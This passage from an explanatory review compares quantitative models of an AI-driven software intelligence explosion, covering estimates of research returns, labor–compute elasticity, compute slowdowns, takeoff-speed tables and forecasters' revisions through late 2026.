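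The new labor immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The model's formula gives about 15. Thirty times as many researchers speed up progress only 2.8-fold because they duplicate some of each other's work, and thinking 30 times as fast adds a factor of 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements. Their range also covers roughly what the CES function gives for σ between 0.5 and 1 if nobody duplicates work. But after the start, the simulation always uses σ = 1, so research effort has no ceiling.

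What happens next depends on the returns to research. In this model,

growth rate of software = constant × S^(λα − β)

S is the level of software, α is labor's weight, λ allows for duplicated work, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. When software doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research labor, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λα). The next improvements are also harder, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λα is greater than β, or equivalently if

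r = λα / β > 1

This r already includes labor's weight, so its threshold is 1. The earlier definition, λ/(1 − φ), leaves labor's weight out and has a threshold of 2 when the weights are equal. (β is the same as 1 − φ.)

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They use a log-uniform distribution, which gives r about a 60% chance of exceeding 1. With their median values for the other parameters, each doubling of software takes 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, 12% less if r is 2.5, and 15% more if r is 0.6. An r slightly above 1 therefore accelerates progress only gently, and most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump.

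The model also assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits on a logarithmic scale, and progress then starts to slow. Davidson and Houlden guess that the full distance is 6 to 16 factors of ten. Part of that guess comes from applying Chinchilla scaling to the human brain, a step Tillman doubts.

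These are the results:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The first column counts progress from software and compute together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has recently contributed half, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress. They have little confidence in the specific numbers, but conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now, and possibly more than ten times. A 30-fold speed-up would require a new paradigm.

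Two variants make the model more realistic. In one, the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, so that training does not hold up the faster research. This hardly changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before fully automating it. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%, partly because this variant starts further from the limits of software and with a higher r.

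In this model, a fixed stock of chips can support such a takeoff only if it is already large enough to train the AI that begins it. As an illustration, Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations. On today's chips, using the earlier assumptions, that would require about 6 GW of data center capacity for 90 days.

### Where the estimates of r come from

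Nobody has measured r for automated research. Davidson and Houlden began with an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then made five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their initial training | 4 |
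| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before the takeoff | 1.2 |

The two adjustments for compute cut r from 4 to 1.7, so compute limits matter a lot in this model even though σ is 1. The larger adjustment is based on comparing two estimates for image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months by Epoch AI's measure but only every 16 months by an OpenAI measure that held the models' performance constant. The adjustments are mostly judgments, and a moderate change in any of them could move the median below 1.

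Ho and Whitfill made their own estimates of the returns in 2025. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates exceeded 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was wide. Papers are a poor measure because ideas spread between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information past some layers of a network and drew heavily on computer vision research.

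Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried data from OpenAI after November 2022. If software improves at a constant rate, the returns equal the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort. In natural logarithms, software efficiency grew 1.1 a year (about threefold), compute spending 1.3 (3.7-fold) and staff 0.85 (2.3-fold). With a weight of about two thirds on compute,

returns = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

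This is the return when labor and compute grow together. If compute stops growing and σ is 1, only labor's third of the effort remains, and effective returns fall to about 0.32. This figure can be compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, and it implies that progress slows soon after automation.

The gap between 0.32 and 1.2 comes partly from labor's weight, which is a third in Ho and Whitfill's calculation and a half in Davidson and Houlden's. The rest comes from what counts as a doubling of software. Ho and Whitfill count only the compute saved in training, while Davidson and Houlden also convert smarter models into an equivalent number of extra researchers, and conclude that software doubles every three months. Using that rate in Ho and Whitfill's formula raises the returns from 0.95 to 2.4, the same figure that Davidson and Houlden's median values give before they account for labor's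 weight. Much of the dispute about r therefore concerns how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

Neither the historical data nor the formula can answer that question. The data also leave out research outside the leading companies, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated returns. Besides the trials with randomly assigned compute budgets, Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. They also want to test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

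### Research that depends on compute alone

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite simplification. They assume that research depends only on compute for experiments, so more labor cannot speed it up and a software intelligence explosion is impossible. They measure capability by METR's time horizon.

The result follows in three steps. Algorithms, A, improve according to

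dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms settle into a growth rate of λ/β times that of experiment compute. If A grew faster, ideas would get harder to find more quickly than compute could make up for, and growth would slow until the two were in balance again.

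Next, capability depends on effective compute, which is A multiplied by training compute. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that each 1% of effective compute adds a constant percentage, k, to the time horizon. Finally, if training and experiments keep their shares of total research and development compute,

growth of time horizon = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

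Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that k is about 0.45. If λ/β is 0.95 and compute grows 3.7-fold a year, the formula gives a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the trend METR originally reported. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would double every 14 months. If compute stopped growing, capability would still improve, but more and more slowly.

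To check that k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family used the same algorithms and differed only in compute. The relationship was close to constant over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, with some flattening at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive because it covers only two families.

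They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. On this forecast, AI that can complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute has slowed. The delays also grow if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, rising from two years to seven for one-week tasks at a 50% success rate.

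With staff added to the model, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But this version counts only human staff, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year. It leaves out a sudden thousandfold increase in research labor, the case that matters for takeoff.

Progress has also been faster than these forecasts predicted. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated from benchmark scores that Claude Mythos had a time horizon of around 40 hours. A working month is about 170 hours, which is roughly two doublings longer. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon in the second half of 2027, well before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins. Slower compute growth after 2028 would then delay only later milestones.

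### Models in which compute keeps growing

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both labor and compute change over time. The group is known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years. Over the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then learns to choose experiments as well as the best human researchers (a skill the group calls research taste), and finally improves itself without human researchers.

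A project in this model runs short of compute for experiments, so faster coding helps less and less. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the median ρ between labor and compute is −0.15, or a σ of 0.87. With equal weights and fixed compute, that would limit research effort to about 100 times today's. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, which avoids part of this limit, so most of the fastest takeoffs in the model depend on it.

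The AI Futures Project calculated whether better research taste could sustain an acceleration with no extra compute or coding. In the median case it could not, since each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster. Forethought's comparable figure is about 60%, while 49% of the draws in Tadepalli's task model met both conditions for an explosion. Three quite different methods therefore give roughly even odds of a sustained acceleration, although they share some inputs.

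Growing compute makes slow takeoffs faster in this model, because a loop that stalls on its existing chips can continue when new ones arrive. In simulations using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, the time from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) was under one year in 26% of runs and under three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%. The gap is much larger at three years, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making hardware, which would take longer to have an effect.

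In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasting model to include the training run that turns better software into a new AI model, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, another of the modelers, also adjusted the results for physical delays and for faster hardware production. In a quarter of his cases, Halstead set a minimum takeoff length of six months to allow for steps that must happen in sequence. In three quarters of them, he set a maximum of two, five or ten years, because AI would eventually speed up the supply of compute.

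In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the latest version of the forecasting model to test a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than one wait because companies wait again for each new frontier model, but it stays short because research continues with the previous one. A physical delay that held up each new frontier model in the same way should have a similar effect.

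Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting AI capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, this research starts with 64% of the company's compute, so the limit would cut its share by more than three quarters. By their estimate, even a shortage that severe would only delay a takeoff.

METR's simpler model, by Thomas Kwa, has 8 parameters instead of 33. It assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, and that AI never automates every research task. It combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, with only 12% to 35% of the weight on labor. AI still automates 99% of AI research around 2032 in the median simulation, and research output in 2035 is typically 300 to 3,000 times higher. The weight on labor barely affects the date because automation and chip purchases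 both contribute to progress. Kwa also argues that the exact value of σ matters little, since the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. At ρ = −0.15, with equal weights, research effort after such a change would be about 10% to 30% lower than under Cobb-Douglas. But the model forecasts when automation arrives, and a takeoff after that could change the ratio far more.

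Epoch AI's GATE model covers the widest range of feedback loops. It divides software and hardware research into tasks, and AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. Research also depends on compute for experiments and for running AI. Unlike the other models here, GATE includes the feedback from AI's effects on the wider economy to AI progress. With its median parameters, human-level AI arrives in 2034. The AI Futures Project notes that GATE's creators do not claim it models the period after full automation well, so GATE is better evidence about when a takeoff might start than about how fast it would be.

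The table compares the models:

| Model | Compute | Labor and compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Fixed | σ = 1 | About 60% chance of 3 years' progress in 1 year |
| Ho and Whitfill | Fixed | σ = 1, compute has two thirds of the weight | Acceleration fades |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Grows, then slows after about 2028 | Labor has no effect | Progress slows with compute |
| AI Futures Project | Grows, then slows | σ about 0.87 | 26% chance of superintelligence within 1 year of automated coding |
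| METR | Grows 2.6-fold a year, then slows | σ = 1 | 99% automation around 2032; no takeoff forecast |
| GATE | Grows, with feedback from the economy | Both are research inputs | Human-level AI in 2034 |

### The same takeoff at different elasticities

These models differ in many ways, so the scenario below changes one assumption at a time. It uses the earlier equation for algorithmic progress with Davidson and Houlden's median values (φ = 0.75 and λ = 0.6, with equal weights on labor and compute). It assumes that software doubled every three months before automation, and that automation multiplies research labor by 1,000 on the first day. After that, labor grows in proportion to both algorithm quality and the number of chips. The table shows how long it takes to make the software progress that would have taken one year and six years at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden count six years of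 software progress as three years of total AI progress.

| σ | Speed-up on the first day | 1 year's worth, fixed compute | 6 years' worth, fixed compute | 1 year's worth, compute tripling yearly | 6 years' worth, compute tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 11 months | 60 years | 9 months | 5.6 years |
| 0.87 | 4.7× | 3 months | 7.3 years | 3 months | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 7.9× | 6 weeks | 6 months | 6 weeks | 5 months |
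| 2 | 28× | 8 days | 2 weeks | 8 days | 2 weeks |

At σ = 0.5, multiplying labor by a thousand barely doubles research effort, and progress on fixed chips soon falls below its old pace. If compute instead triples every year, progress stays close to its old pace and never accelerates much. This nearly matches Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which the growth of compute determines the growth of everything else.

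At σ = 1, the six years' worth of progress takes about six months even without new chips. Tripling compute shortens that by less than a month, because most of the progress happens before many of the chips arrive. Additional hardware therefore matters most when labor is a poor substitute for compute.

The row for σ = 0.87 shows that small differences in σ can have a large effect in the long run. With fixed compute, lowering σ from 1 to 0.87 lengthens the takeoff from six months to more than seven years, but in both cases the first year's worth of progress happens within three months.

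The two-week result for σ = 2 is implausible because a large training run can take three months. The equation exaggerates the fastest cases because it leaves out training runs and sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It also sets no limit on how good software can become. However, it assumes that better algorithms do not reduce the compute that experiments need, which biases it toward slower progress. If experiments came to need less compute as fast as AI labor did, progress would eventually accelerate in every row, because φ + λ is 1.35.

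The elasticity is not the only source of disagreement. The next table keeps σ at 1 and replaces Davidson and Houlden's values with Ho and Whitfill's, again starting with 1,000 times the labor:

| Assumptions at σ = 1 | 6 years' worth, fixed compute | 6 years' worth, compute tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden's median values | 6 months | 5 months |
| Software triples each year, returns of 0.95 | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |
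| The same, with two thirds of the weight on compute | 8.6 years | 2.9 years |

The elasticity, σ, has the largest effect when it is low, but two groups that agree that σ is 1 can still disagree on how long a takeoff takes. Their estimates can differ by a factor of 17 if compute is fixed, and by a factor of about six or seven if it keeps tripling. The gap is smaller when compute grows because the growth shortens takeoff most in the pessimistic cases.

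### How forecasters have changed their minds

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its model for *AI 2027* had a central estimate of January 2027 for a superhuman coder, an AI system that codes as well as a company's best programmers but much faster and in many copies. By December 2025, the group had moved this estimate to December 2031. About two of the five added years came from lower estimates of the effects of early automation, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns. Including experiment compute in the model added about one year, slower projected growth in compute and staff added another, and changes to other parameters added the rest. Physical limits therefore accounted for between one and two years of the shift.

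In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the expected arrival of automated coding earlier again, by about a year and a half, to mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. They changed their forecasts mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. They had also cut their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

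At about the same time, Todd, like Greenblatt, thought AI had made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, and doubted that the acceleration was already large. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the AI Futures Model put takeoff about two years later, in 2028.

The largest recent revision followed METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect an AI system that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest among them, had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving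 before 2029.

Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many skeptics remain.

These revisions respond to an observed speed-up at a company whose compute was growing quickly, not to a new estimate of σ or of the returns to research on fixed chips. The November 10 forecast also came out before Tadepalli's argument that extra research compute caused much of the acceleration. If AI caused 44% of the acceleration instead of 80%, AI alone made progress about 1.4 times as fast instead of 1.7. That would still be faster than Todd's estimate for the spring, but it would weaken the case for moving the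 takeoff date all the way to 2027.
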